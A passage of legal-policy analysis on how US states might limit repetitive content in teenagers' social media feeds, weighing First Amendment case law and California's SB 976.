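The law is therefore least favourable to some of the most precise limits. A cap on dieting videos targets the harm that worried Meta's researchers, but protecting children isn't enough by itself to justify a content-based rule. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state hadn't proved that the games caused harm. The evidence on dieting videos has a similar weakness, since Meta's study couldn't show which way the causation ran.

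Requiring a minimum gap between similar posts is a promising compromise. The Supreme Court held in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) that a law isn't content-based merely because someone has to read a message to apply it. A state could therefore argue that a rule treating chess lessons and dieting videos alike is content-neutral, even though software has to compare the posts. The companies would reply that the order of posts is part of their expression, and the state would have to justify breaking up runs of harmless posts.

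Data limits are safer in court but can miss much of the harm. Under SB 976, a teenager without parental consent could still see a dangerous challenge because it was popular with other users. A teenager whose parents consent gets the ordinary ranker, with no limit on repetition. A state could add a neutral limit on repetition to both kinds of feed. This would matter most for teenagers whose parents agree to personalisation without knowing what the ranker has learned about them.
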